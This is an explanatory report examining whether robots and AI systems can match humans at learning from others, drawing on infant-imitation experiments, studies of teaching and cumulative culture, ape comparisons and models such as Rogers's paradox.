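# Can robots match humans at learning from other people?

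## What does the claim say, and who makes it?

Social learning is learning from other people by watching them, listening to them, taking lessons from them or studying what they have made. Humans learn most of what they know this way, including their language and nearly everything taught in school. Psychologists and anthropologists study it as an ability of humans and other animals. In debates about artificial intelligence, people also cite it as a reason to think that machines fall short of humans and, in the popular version of the argument, always will. "Robot" in those debates can mean a machine with arms and wheels or software without a body, such as the programs behind chatbots.

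Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Humans owe their abilities mainly to learning from others.
2. Learning from others depends on certain capacities, such as working out what another person means to do.
3. Machines lack these capacities.
4. Machines cannot acquire them.

*Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents* (Hillier, Tan and Jiang, 2024), a survey of how far machine learning mirrors human social learning, states the opening claim about humans in its usual form, that our species owes its success to knowledge that builds up across generations rather than to bigger brains. The French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene describes an experiment in *How We Learn* (2020) that illustrates the kind of capacity the argument concerns. An adult looks at a new toy in front of a two- or three-year-old and says "Oh, a wog!", and the child learns the name at once. If the same words come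 from a loudspeaker on the ceiling while the adult stays silent, the child learns nothing. Dehaene's explanation is that the child has to work out what a speaker intends to name, and a loudspeaker gives no clue. A machine that only pairs sounds with pictures does not work out what the speaker intends.

Only the last claim on the list supports the word "never". Someone can agree that human learning depends on reading intentions and that today's machines read them badly or not at all, and still expect engineers to fix this in ten years or fifty. A list of current failures does little to establish that no future machine could succeed. Dehaene gives the example of CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that website visitors must read to prove they are human. For years software could not read them well, but in 2017 a program read them almost as well as people do. To support "never", one needs a reason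 that holds for all future designs, for instance that learning from others takes feelings or a living body and that no machine could have either.

### The terms for human learning

Opening a jar of pickles illustrates the main terms. A child who is alone and pulls at the lid, bangs it and finally twists it off is doing individual learning, which relies on her own trial, error and observation. If she gets the idea of twisting from watching her father, that is social learning. Copying his movements is imitation. If she notices only that the lid comes off and then removes it in her own way, that is emulation, which means copying the result but not the actions. Her father is teaching when he changes what he does for her benefit, such as by slowing down and putting her hand on the lid. The jar of pickles is a product of cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique that generations have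 built up until no one person could have invented them alone. Different people worked out how to make glass, how to make a screw thread and how to preserve vegetables in vinegar.

None of this is unique to humans, except perhaps the last part. *Learning through others*, an essay on the American Academy of Arts and Sciences website, points out that many species of rats learn what to eat by observing what other rats eat and what happens to them afterwards. This is much safer than each rat tasting everything itself.

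Writers draw the line between imitation and emulation in different places. Hillier and colleagues, following the psychologist Michael Tomasello, reserve the term "true imitation" for a learner who models the intention behind an action. They call copying without the intention emulation, even when the learner also copies the movements. A robot arm that reproduces a person's movements exactly is therefore imitating under the simpler definition, which counts only copied movements, but only emulating under Tomasello's. Two people can agree about everything the robot does and still disagree about whether it imitates.

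### The terms for machine learning

Most of the machines in this debate are neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple units with adjustable connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the weights store what the network has learned. Dehaene compares training, which adjusts the weights, to a hunter correcting his rifle's scope. If a shot lands five centimetres too far to the right, the hunter uses the size and direction of the miss to work out how to turn the scope. Training corrects millions of weights at once in this way, but in very small steps, so it may take thousands or even billions of repetitions.

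A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run a vast amount of mostly human-written text through the network and adjust its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. They then usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

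A policy is the rule by which a machine chooses its next action from what it observes. A robot arm's policy, for example, turns camera images into joint movements. One way to improve a policy is reinforcement learning, in which the machine gets a score but is never told the right action. It tries different actions, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score can come late, as in chess, where it arrives at checkmate, long after the move that decided the game. Dehaene describes one remedy, which is to train an actor that chooses the moves alongside a critic that learns to predict the final score. The actor can then use the critic's running estimate instead of waiting for the end.

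A program that improves at Go by playing against itself is doing something close to individual learning. In pretraining, by contrast, a model learns to predict text that people have made, and learning from people's products is social learning on the ordinary definition. Hillier and colleagues argue that much of machine learning counts as social learning, though researchers often fail to recognise it as such. So the claim that machines do not learn from people is false as stated, and those who make it must mean something narrower.

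### Five forms of the claim

What they mean varies, and the evidence that would settle one version often has no bearing on another.

The efficiency form of the claim is that machines need far more examples than people to reach the same skill. A person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would take 92,000 years, according to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025). Gaps of this size support the claim, particularly if they persist as training methods improve. A machine that learned a new task from about as many demonstrations as a person needs would be evidence against it. It is hard to decide how much earlier learning to count. A machine that needs three demonstrations after pretraining on much of the internet is very quick if the pretraining is ignored and very slow if it is counted, and a person's childhood raises the same problem.

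The interaction form of the claim is about live teaching, in which a good teacher watches the pupil and adjusts, and the pupil asks questions and follows the teacher's gaze. Machines have mostly learned from fixed collections of data, as Hillier and colleagues observe of social-learning techniques in particular. This may also explain part of the efficiency gap. Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* reports a framework that attributes children's speed more to how they learn, actively and with other people, than to how much they hear. Evidence that machines gained nothing from a responsive teacher that they could not get from a recording, or that they lost the lesson by the following day, would support the interaction form. If someone corrected a household robot once, in ordinary speech, and a week later it did the job properly in a different kitchen,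 that would be hard to reconcile with the claim.

The claim about groups is that machines, unlike people, can't build knowledge together. One way to test this is to let many machines communicate and work over many rounds. The claim would be stronger if the group did no better than its best member, or if the machines settled into repeating each other's mistakes. It would be weaker if later rounds built on what earlier rounds found and reached results that a single machine with the same total computing time did not.

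Another form of the claim concerns innovation. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik: "there would be no point to imitation if each generation didn't also innovate". On this view, machines may copy very well but remain at the level of what they copied. If so, a machine's best work should stay within reach of the best human examples in its training. A single expert-checked result that no person had found would be a counterexample. A defender could still ask whether the machine found it by recombining old ideas, but human inventors often do that too.

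The membership form of the claim is the hardest to test. It holds that some know-how belongs to a community and that only those who take part in the community's life can have it. If machines kept failing at tasks that depend on unwritten and changing practice, however much text they had read, that would be evidence for it. If insiders could not tell a machine's judgement in such matters from a colleague's, that would be evidence against it. But a defender may grant the machine every success and still say that it does not belong, in which case the disagreement is about what machines are rather than what they can do.

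### What "match" means

"Match" can refer to at least five comparisons: how much teaching the learner needs, how good the result is, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how fast the skill spreads to others, and whether the learner can add to it. A machine can easily do better than people on one of these and worse on another. According to Dehaene, AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's company DeepMind, could defeat any human champion on the standard 19-by-19 board but couldn't transfer its skill to a 15-by-15 board, so its range was narrower than an ordinary club player's.

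Skills tend to spread faster among machines than among people. Suppose a robot needs a thousand demonstrations to learn to fold shirts and a teenager needs five. The robot's owner can then copy the trained weights to ten thousand robots of the same build, while each additional teenager needs another five demonstrations. Whether the robot has matched the teenager depends on whether we count the demonstrations needed to teach one learner or the demonstrations per shirt folded.

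The answer also depends on whether the machine is compared with one person or a group. Tests of AI usually compare a machine with one person working alone. Someone who thinks human ability lies mainly in groups will consider that the wrong comparison, and will want the machine, or many machines, compared with a laboratory or a profession.

### Who holds it, and how strongly

The "for Now" in the full title of Dehaene's book, *How We Learn: Why Brains Learn Better Than Any Machine . . . for Now*, accurately describes his position. Kirkus Reviews gives the publication date as 28 January 2020. The book lists six functions that "most current artificial systems are missing", though he says the list is probably partial. Social learning is on it, as are abstract concepts and learning from a single trial. Dehaene uses "social learning" to mean that people can put what they know into words and pass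 on just the useful part, as when they give a stranger directions to the market. A network's knowledge is spread across hundreds of millions of weights, so nobody can pick out a piece and pass it on.

Dehaene does not think this is permanent. The philosopher Jacob Browning, reviewing the book for Public Seminar, notes that Dehaene assumes a network can be conscious whether it is made of cells or silicon. Browning adds that AI researchers were already pursuing the abilities that Dehaene thinks make humans better learners, including learning with guidance from teachers. Part of the 2020 diagnosis is now out of date. In 2024, Hillier and colleagues wrote that agents built on language models can communicate with one another without anyone developing a method for it from scratch. Dehaene's doubt still has some force on the separate question of whether the words a model produces accurately reflect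 what its weights contain.

Linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro and Jennifer Rodger, a professor of biological sciences, both at the University of Western Australia, made a more recent and broader claim in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, published in The Conversation on 6 February 2026. They argue that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, so measuring AI against individuals misses most of it. They point out that no scientist works alone and that infants begin learning through touch, movement, imitation and shared attention. AI systems, they write, "process information in isolation". They add that the training data represents only a small part of humanity, since around 80% of online content is in just ten of the more than 7,000 languages people speak.

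Rodriguez Louro and Rodger call the comparison a "category error", which sounds like an objection of principle, but their conclusion is a weaker claim about the evidence in February 2026. They say that talk of AI surpassing human intelligence remains hype until machines can take part in the collective, embodied and ethical side of thinking, and that "there is no evidence they can". One could already dispute this then, because Hillier and colleagues had described cooperative groups of language-model agents in 2024. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger would presumably answer that agents exchanging messages are not cooperating in the sense they mean. They do not say in the article what observation would change their minds.

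Other researchers cited in the debate are no more absolute. Gopnik treats large AI models as a cultural technology, comparable to the printing press, and the summary of her July 2026 essay *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* describes what AI "still" can't do. The sociologist Harry Collins holds that some knowledge comes only through socialisation into a community, and that nobody yet knows how to socialise a machine. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is a source for the claim that humans owe their abilities to learning from each other, which implies nothing about what machines can acquire. MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI* reports that Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist there, called the way today's AI develops "nothing like human learning" at a symposium of an initiative that studies how to replicate intelligence in artificial systems. Caroline Rowland of the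 Max Planck Institute, one of the researchers behind the work on toddlers, says in Neuroscience News's *Why Children Learn Language Faster Than AI* that "AI researchers could learn a lot from babies".

A few named authors go further. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued in 1980 that computers would never learn as humans do. Their main reason was that expert skill is intuitive and sensitive to context, not that people learn it from each other. The French philosopher Daniel Andler comes closer to the subject of this report. According to the publisher's description of his *Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine*, AI does not know the concrete situations that humans meet and will therefore never ("jamais") have access to feeling or to openness towards others. This argument is meant to cover future machines, but it assumes that no machine could ever be in such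 situations. A robot that lives and works among people would cast some doubt on that assumption.

But the strong wording appears mostly in headlines. The Brighter Side of News ran a story, apparently on the same toddler research, under the title *Children's brains learn language in ways AI can't imitate, study finds*, yet the story itself suggests that the findings may help scientists design machines that learn through interaction. BBC Science Focus' *It's time to accept AI will never think like a human* opens with software for diagnosing COVID-19 that had learned to rely on the fonts hospitals used in their documents. That failure is a good reason to distrust those programs, but it has no bearing on what a differently built machine could learn.

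## How do people learn from one another?

The idea that learning from others takes special capacities comes largely from experiments with infants and young children. Psychologists can watch these capacities appear one by one, before children start school or understand much of what they are told. The experiments also help to separate what a child gains from being with another person from what she gains just from seeing and hearing the right things.

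### Gaze and company

In their first year, babies start to follow their caregiver's gaze, to attract the caregiver's attention and to respond when the caregiver tries to attract theirs. Psychologists call these abilities joint attention. According to *How relevant is social interaction in second language learning?*, joint attention gives child and adult common ground, and the adult, as the expert, uses eye gaze to guide the child to what is worth learning. A child who hears a new word in a room full of unfamiliar objects can follow the speaker's gaze and narrow the possible meanings to one or two.

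Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, tested whether the speaker's physical presence matters. Very young babies can tell apart the sounds of all the world's languages, but between six and twelve months they become much worse at telling foreign sounds apart. The University of Washington team gave nine-month-old American babies from English-speaking homes twelve 25-minute sessions over four weeks. One group sat on a blanket about a metre from a Mandarin speaker, who read children's books aloud, played with toys, used the babies' names and often looked them in the eye. A control group had the same kind of sessions in English. Of the 32 babies who began, 21 finished, ten of them in the Mandarin group.

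The researchers then played each baby a repeating Mandarin syllable that sometimes changed to a similar one, a contrast that English doesn't have. A baby who turned her head at the change got to see a mechanical toy, such as a bear banging a drum. Guessing would give a score of 50%. The Mandarin group averaged 65.7% and the English group 56.7%. After five hours of Mandarin, the American babies did statistically as well as babies in Taiwan who had heard the language all their lives.

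Another 32 babies got the same speakers and materials on professionally made DVDs, half with picture and sound and half with sound alone. The 28 who finished did no better than the babies who had heard only English, even though the recordings gave them about 50,000 Mandarin syllables on average, compared with about 33,000 in the live sessions.

So the amount of speech can't explain the difference, but attention might. On a five-point scale, observers rated the babies' attention at 3.53 in the live Mandarin sessions, 2.79 for video and 1.48 for sound alone. Babies may have learned less from the recordings because they were bored. But the video group paid far more attention than the sound-only group and learned no more. Kuhl and colleagues think a live person provides both motivation and information. The babies followed the speaker's gaze to the toy or picture she was naming, which may have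 helped them pick out the word from the rest of her speech, and then the sounds within it.

Fifteen years later, Kuhl and two colleagues used the Mandarin videos again in an experiment described in UConn Today's *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (2018). Thirty-one nine-month-olds could start a video by touching a screen, some alone and others with another baby beside them. Brain recordings showed more mature processing of the foreign sounds in the babies with a partner, and the effect was larger the more often the researchers brought in a new one. Neither viewing time nor the number of screen touches explained the difference.

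The other baby knew no Mandarin, so it could not have taught the language. Kuhl's explanation is that a companion makes a baby more alert, which helps it learn. If so, part of what a live person does for a baby may have no counterpart in a machine, because a neural network in training processes every example in its data without needing to be kept alert.

Gaze also seems to matter, though the evidence is a correlation. In a related study, babies from English-speaking homes had sessions with Spanish-speaking tutors. Neuroscience News' *Social Skills Linked to Second Language Learning in Infants* reports that the babies who shifted their gaze more during the sessions later had stronger brain responses to Spanish sounds. Babies who are good at sharing attention may also learn faster for some other reason.

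Experiments with video calls, in which the person on screen can react to the child, give conflicting results on whether a lack of responsiveness explains why young children learn less from screens. *Effects of screen exposure on young children's cognitive development*, a review, reports that 15-month-olds who learned something on a touchscreen did not transfer it to real objects, but that responsive communication with an experimenter on a screen can overcome this kind of deficit. *Let's Chat* reports that on-screen responsiveness was not enough for toddlers to learn words from video. It also discusses observations of video calls with a grandparent, in which babies started more episodes of joint attention when the mother sitting next to them did so too. Some children may need a person in the room to show them that they can interact with the person on the screen.

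### Direct address and other people's goals

Adults who want to teach a baby something usually look her in the eye, say her name and switch to the sing-song voice that people use with infants. In their theory of natural pedagogy, the developmental psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely propose that infants take these signals to mean the adult is about to show them something new and worth knowing. Király, Csibra and Gergely argue in *Beyond rational imitation* that this lets a child learn things whose point she cannot see. For example, eating with a fork is harder than eating with the fingers, so a child who accepted only what made sense to her would not learn to use one.

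Infants also interpret actions that nobody performs for their benefit. According to Gergely and Csibra, infants expect people to reach their goals by the most efficient means the situation allows. This expectation links the goal, the action and the constraints on the person, so an observer who knows two of them can infer the third. For example, someone who sees a man push a door open with his hip while carrying two bags of shopping can conclude that he wants to get through the door and is using his hip because his hands are full.

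In 2002, Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király tested whether 14-month-olds apply this kind of reasoning when they imitate. An adult leaned forward and switched on a touch-sensitive lamp with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this while holding a blanket around herself with both hands, as if she were cold, and others saw her do it with her hands free on the table. A week later, nine of the 13 infants who had seen her hands free (69%) touched the lamp with their own heads, compared with three of the 14 who had seen her hands occupied (21%). The researchers called this rational imitation. On their account, infants who saw that she could have used her hands inferred that there must be some reason to use the head, while those who saw her hands occupied inferred that she used her head only because her hands were busy, a reason that didn't apply to them.

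The experiment became a standard example of how early in life children read intentions, but other psychologists soon offered explanations that require much less of the infant. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, pointed out that a woman wrapped in a blanket looks odd and might distract a baby from what she does with her head. They repeated the two original conditions and added two new ones, with 58 infants in all.

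| What the infants saw | Infants who copied the head touch |
|---|---|
| Hands free | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Hands occupied by the blanket | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Hands occupied, after five minutes of play with the wrapped-up adult | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Hands free, with two red smiley faces on the table | 8 of 15 (53%) |

Once the infants were used to the blanket, they copied the head touch as often as if the adult's hands had been free. Under the rational account, they should have copied it less, because five minutes of watching her play ball without using her hands should have made it even clearer that she couldn't use them. The smiley-face result is weaker evidence for distraction, since the 53% did not differ significantly from either of the original results. Beisert and colleagues add that dogs have shown the same selective copying in experiments, which also suggests that a fairly simple process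 could produce it.

Markus Paulus and colleagues had proposed an explanation based on posture a year earlier. An infant who leans forward to touch a lamp with her head has to support herself with her hands on the table. They argued that seeing an action activates the infant's own motor programme for it only if the adult's posture resembles hers. They had one adult press her hands on two balls on the table and another hold her hands in the air, and infants copied the head touch most when the adult's hands were on the table, with or without the balls. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, replied that such results have other explanations. The posture account also does not easily explain why the infants in Beisert's experiment who had got used to the blanket copied an adult whose hands were not near the table. *Thirteen-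 to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, a later study, found that infants could remember and copy an unfamiliar action but found no sign that they reasoned about it.

Király, Csibra and Gergely have themselves given up the 2002 explanation in its original form. They object that it could not be proved wrong, because both copying the head touch and not copying it counted as evidence of rational inference. It also left out that all the infants used their hands at some point, so those who copied the head touch did so even though they knew an easier way. The new account adds natural pedagogy. Because the adult addressed the infants, they took the head touch as something she wanted them to learn, unless her hands were full, which already explained why she used her head.

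To test this, Király and colleagues showed 69 infants aged 14 months the same actions in one of two ways. Some infants sat opposite the adult, who called them by name and made eye contact between demonstrations. Others were playing on the floor when an adult came in, lit the lamp with her head three times and left without looking at them. The infants whom the adult addressed copied the head touch more often when her hands had been free. Among those who just happened to see it, whether her hands were free made no significant difference. Both groups watched for about the same length of time, so distraction by the blanket should have affected both.

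In a second experiment, with 45 infants, the adult made eye contact and spoke in a friendly voice, but stopped two centimetres short of the lamp, which stayed dark. Few infants copied her, which showed that eye contact and a friendly voice are not enough to make infants copy every action they see. Her presence at the test a week later made no significant difference, which suggests that the infants weren't copying mainly to please her.

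This does not end the dispute. With about 17 infants in each group, the lack of a difference among the bystanders is weak evidence, and the new account does not easily explain why infants copied the head touch once they were used to the blanket. The experiments reliably show that 14-month-olds copy selectively, but how much reasoning this involves is still uncertain. If distraction or posture explains the results, a machine would need much less than a theory of other minds to copy selectively.

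The infants' copying was also quite loose. Of the 28 in the first experiment who tried the head touch, only three used the forehead, as the adult had, and ten began with the mouth. They seem to have learned something like "touch it with your head" and worked out the movement for themselves, which puts their copying somewhere between imitation and emulation.

### Copying useless steps

Older children copy more exactly, including steps that do nothing. If an adult taps a box with a stick before opening it, many children will tap the box too. Psychologists call this over-imitation. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten reported in 2005 that children copied useless steps that chimpanzees left out.

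The children may copy the step partly because they don't realise it is useless. That can't be the whole explanation, because preschoolers in a study by Ben Kenward, cited by Király and colleagues, copied actions they had already discovered to be unnecessary. Kenward thinks the children took the actions for norms, meaning the way one is supposed to do it. Other researchers think children copy to show that they belong with the person they are copying. A child can have more than one of these motives, and a four-year-old who taps the box may not be able to say why she does it.

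The habit of copying every step makes more sense outside the laboratory. Someone learning to bake bread may see no point in letting the dough rest for an hour, but if she doesn't, the loaf will be heavy. Many skills include steps like this, whose purpose the learner can't see and the teacher may not know either. A learner who drops every step she can't explain will lose some that matter, and over generations this would limit how much technique a group can accumulate. Copying everything preserves those steps, along with some that never did anything. It is a good policy when mistakes have serious consequences, provided the person being copied is competent.

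### Choosing whom to copy

This gives learners a reason to be choosy about whom they copy. A newcomer to a fishing village can't judge nets, but she can copy the fisher whose boat comes home full, the one others go to for advice, or the knot most of them tie. Researchers call these copying by skill, by prestige and by majority. All three let her use knowledge she can't assess directly, but they can also mislead her. The best catch may have been luck, people may defer to an old captain because he is rich, and the majority may all have learned the same bad knot from one person.

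At about a year old, children already copy other infants differently from how they copy adults. Preschoolers also respond to how the people around them behave. In *Positive Peer Groups Support Preschoolers’ Word Learning*, Breitfeld, Snoberger and Saffran (2026) showed 44 children between three and five years old animated videos of a classroom with either a positive or a negative peer group, and then taught them new words. Seeing a positive group helped the children learn the words. This effect has more to do with social atmosphere than with competence, and it fits Kuhl's finding that company can help a child learn even when the companion knows nothing about the subject.

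Psychologists disagree about whether children follow simple rules such as "copy the majority" or work out in each case who is likely to know. *Socially intelligent machines that learn from humans and help humans learn* (Gweon, Fan and Kim, 2023) argues for the second view. It describes experiments in which children rate a teacher who demonstrates only one of a toy's several functions as less helpful than a teacher who demonstrates the only function a toy has. Both teachers told the truth, so children who simply trusted whoever had been accurate would rate them equally. To tell them apart, a child has to consider what each teacher knew and could have shown.

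### Reasoning about the teacher's choice

Hyowon Gweon, a psychologist at Stanford University, calls her general theory inferential social learning. Its central idea is that learners think about why a teacher chose an example, and so learn more than they would from the example alone. Teachers, in turn, choose examples based on what the learner already knows, which researchers call pedagogical sampling. Gweon and colleagues use "teacher" for anyone who produces something a learner can learn from, whether or not they mean to teach. The theory predicts that people learn most when both sides cooperate.

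Suppose a visitor to an island knows that either all the berries there are edible or only the red ones are. She considers the two possibilities equally likely, and half the berries are red. An islander gives her one edible berry, and it is red.

If he picked it at random from the edible ones, it was certain to be red in the case where only red berries are edible and had a 50% chance of being red in the case where all are. Her belief that only red berries are edible therefore rises from 1/2 to

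1 ÷ (1 + 0.5) = 2/3.

Now suppose that he knows the berries and chose this one to help her. If all the berries were edible, he could have proved it at once by giving her a blue one. He would then have had little reason to pick a red one. If we assume that he would do so only 20% of the time, her belief rises to

1 ÷ (1 + 0.2) = 0.83.

She has seen the same berry in both cases. If the berries were picked at random, two red ones would bring her to 0.80 and three to 0.89, so she learns more from one berry chosen by a helpful teacher than from two random ones. Good teaching can therefore reduce the number of examples a learner needs.

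The 20% was an assumption, but we can calculate such a figure from a rule proposed by Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths. Under this rule, a helpful teacher picks each example with a probability proportional to how strongly the learner would believe the truth after seeing it. Suppose all the berries are edible. A visitor who thinks the choice was random would give the truth a probability of 1/3 after a red berry and be certain of it after a blue one. The islander therefore picks red and blue in the ratio 1/3 to 1, or red 25% of the time. A visitor who expects this and gets a red berry will give "only red" a probability of 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.80. If the islander in turn expects her to reason that way, he picks red even less often, one time in six, which raises her probability for "only red" to 0.86. The visitor therefore learns more from a single berry the more she and the islander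 can rely on each other's reasoning.

If the islander was handing over whatever was nearest, the visitor's trust in him has made her overconfident, and her confidence should have stopped at 2/3.

In the experiments that Gweon and colleagues describe, a teacher who says she knows all about a complicated toy presses a red button, and the toy lights up. Children conclude that the button works the light and that the toy does nothing else, since a helpful expert would have shown them the rest. They then explore the toy less than children whose teacher was unfamiliar with it or was interrupted partway through the demonstration. Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues reported this narrowing effect of teaching in 2011. The children's inference is sensible, but it may lead them to miss whatever the teacher left out.

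The comparison with the interrupted teacher is useful because those children had also seen a knowledgeable adult operate the toy, but they could not take her silence about other functions as information. The difference between the groups is harder to explain by a distracting blanket or a matching posture, although the interruption could also have affected the children's interest in the toy in other ways.

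Young children can also teach. Gweon and colleagues describe a toy with 20 buttons, of which only three play music. If the learner knows nothing about the toy, children press all 20 buttons, because someone who saw only the three working ones might assume that all 20 do. If the learner already knows that only a few buttons work, but not which ones, children press just those three. They also prefer to demonstrate a toy that the learner would struggle to figure out alone over an easy one. Children need no training to do this, whereas people often need expertise to give a machine input it can use.

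A machine that learned from people the way children do would need to be able to:

- follow a person's gaze or pointing to the thing the person means;
- recognise when someone is addressing it and giving a demonstration for its benefit;
- work out what a person is trying to achieve, and which of her actions were due only to circumstances such as full hands;
- keep a step whose purpose it can't see if there is reason to think that the step matters;
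- judge who is worth learning from, and notice when an accurate teacher has left something out;
- draw conclusions from a teacher's choice of examples, and ask or explore further when that choice tells it little.

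## How much of human ability comes from learning in groups?

Researchers cannot raise a child in isolation to see what she would work out alone, so the evidence that humans owe their abilities mainly to learning from others is indirect. Some of it comes from adults who lost access to local knowledge, and some from comparisons between young children and apes. Mathematical models and laboratory games show the conditions under which a group's knowledge grows or decays.

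### What people fail to work out alone

*How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) describes an 1854 expedition in which Lieutenant Isaac Strain led 27 Americans across the Isthmus of Darien in Panama, ignoring the advice of the Cuna people who lived there. The men had wilderness experience and set out well supplied, but they soon couldn't find food. When their fishhook broke, they couldn't make the spears, hooks, weirs and canoes that the Cuna made routinely. They tried to signal to each other with gunshots, but the high-pitched sound didn't carry through the forest as the Cuna's drums did. They poisoned themselves with plants and animals, including a deadly toad, and lived mostly on palm nuts, whose acid damaged their teeth. Six men died before a British survey team with Cuna guides rescued the rest.

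Strain's men had language, large brains and a willingness to cooperate, so Henrich concludes that what they lacked was the knowledge the Cuna had inherited. A single disaster is weak evidence, since explorers who coped are less likely to have their stories retold. The men were also starving and had far less time to experiment than someone who grows up in the forest. But more time might not have solved every problem, because some techniques are very hard to discover by experiment.

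People throughout the tropics eat bitter cassava, a root that releases cyanide unless processed properly. Henrich described in an earlier book how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon process it. They scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but could leave enough cyanide to harm people over years. A cook who tried leaving out the tedious steps would notice nothing wrong at first, and would probably conclude that the shorter recipe was better.

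Maize recipes in the Americas have a similar hidden benefit. Traditional cooks add wood ash, which releases niacin and prevents the disease pellagra. According to Henrich, when researchers asked the cooks why, they said it was just their custom and wasn't necessary.

Long recipes like these survive only if people copy them accurately. If a learner has a 95% chance of getting each of 20 steps right, she gets the whole sequence right only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, she succeeds 82% of the time. Lewis and Laland (2012) modelled the effect of copying accuracy in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*. According to the review *Human cumulative culture* (Dean, Vale and colleagues, 2013), they found that culture does not accumulate without accurate copying, however often people invent things.

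### Toddlers and apes

If humans depend so heavily on knowledge passed down by others, evolution may have given them a special talent for acquiring it. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, children start out with unusually good skills for learning from and communicating with others, and they develop most other distinctively human abilities by using those skills. The rival general intelligence hypothesis holds that larger brains made humans better at every kind of thinking, including remembering and reasoning about objects.

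The general intelligence hypothesis predicts that children too young for school will outperform apes on every kind of task, while the cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts that they will do so mainly on social tasks. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, and the social tasks involved copying, communication and other people's goals. The table gives the average share of correct responses overall and on some of the tasks.

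| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Pointing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The averages fit the cultural intelligence hypothesis well, but much of the social gap comes from the task with the demonstration, which had only three trials. Without it, the children would have scored about 68% on the social tasks and the chimpanzees 49%, so the gap would shrink from 38 percentage points to about 20.

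Humans also designed and ran all the tests, which may have favoured the children. Herrmann and colleagues reply that in earlier studies with these tasks, it didn't seem to matter whether an ape dealt with a human or another ape. The apes were also bolder than the children with new people and objects, so shyness doesn't explain their low scores.

The children's results on causal reasoning are more of a problem for the hypothesis. The children did better than the apes on all three causal tasks that required a judgement before touching anything, such as working out from a rattle which cup held the reward. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctive human ability may therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

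### A box with three stages

Finding out whether children do better because of what they get from each other requires testing them in groups. *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (Dean, Kendal and colleagues, 2012) describes such an experiment. It used a puzzle box with three stages, each of which depended on the one before. Sliding a door gave access to a small reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial let it slide further still to the best. The rewards were carrot, then apple, then grapes for chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys, and increasingly attractive stickers for children aged three and four.

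After 30 hours with the box, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage and four more had reached the middle one. In four other groups, the researchers trained a female to solve the whole box and let her companions watch, but this made little difference. None of the capuchins got past the middle stage in 53 hours. Of the 35 children, 15 reached the last stage in two and a half hours.

The children also worked on the box together. The researchers counted 23 times when one child told another what to do ("push that button there") and 215 when a child gave away a sticker she had won. They saw no teaching or voluntary gifts among the animals. The children who got furthest had received the most instruction and gifts, and every child who reached the last stage had been taught, had received a gift or had mostly copied others. Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity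 make cumulative culture possible.

However, they had not tested children on their own. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, gave the same box to another 35 children, who each worked alone. Nine of them reached the last stage, although they had at most 20 minutes. This was not significantly different, statistically, from the 15 who reached it in groups. The groups did have a clear advantage at the start, as 27 of their 35 children solved at least the first stage, compared with 16 of those working alone. Being in a group may have helped mainly by encouraging children to try.

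So the box did not require cumulative culture in the strict sense of knowledge that no individual could have invented. Reindl and colleagues point out that some researchers use the term for any gradual improvement that people pass on, and the box still qualifies under that looser definition. *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* (Reindl and Tennie, 2018) reports a different experiment, in which young children built towers one after another so that each could learn from those before. The towers did not improve beyond what individual children could build.

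These results suggest that young children are good at acquiring culture but not yet at adding to it. Children working alone also did better than chimpanzees working in groups. This may be because children are more used to buttons and dials, but it is still hard to attribute their whole advantage to social learning.

### When copying does not help the group

Copying spreads knowledge, but it doesn't automatically make a population better off. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed this in 1988 with a simple model. Suppose the right behaviour earns 10 points, but anyone who works it out alone loses 2 points in the process. Someone who learns alone then ends up with 8. Someone who copies gets 10 if the person she copies is right, but nothing if the environment has changed and that person's behaviour is out of date.

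When copiers are rare, nearly everyone they copy has worked out the right behaviour, so they earn close to 10 points and become more common. As they spread, more of them copy other copiers, and outdated behaviour lasts longer. Copying stops spreading when copiers are right 80% of the time, because they then earn 8 points on average, the same as individual learners. If the environment changes in 5% of generations, this happens when about 79% of the population copies. The population then earns no more on average than it did before anyone copied. This result is called Rogers's paradox, because social learning seems to have made humans very successful.

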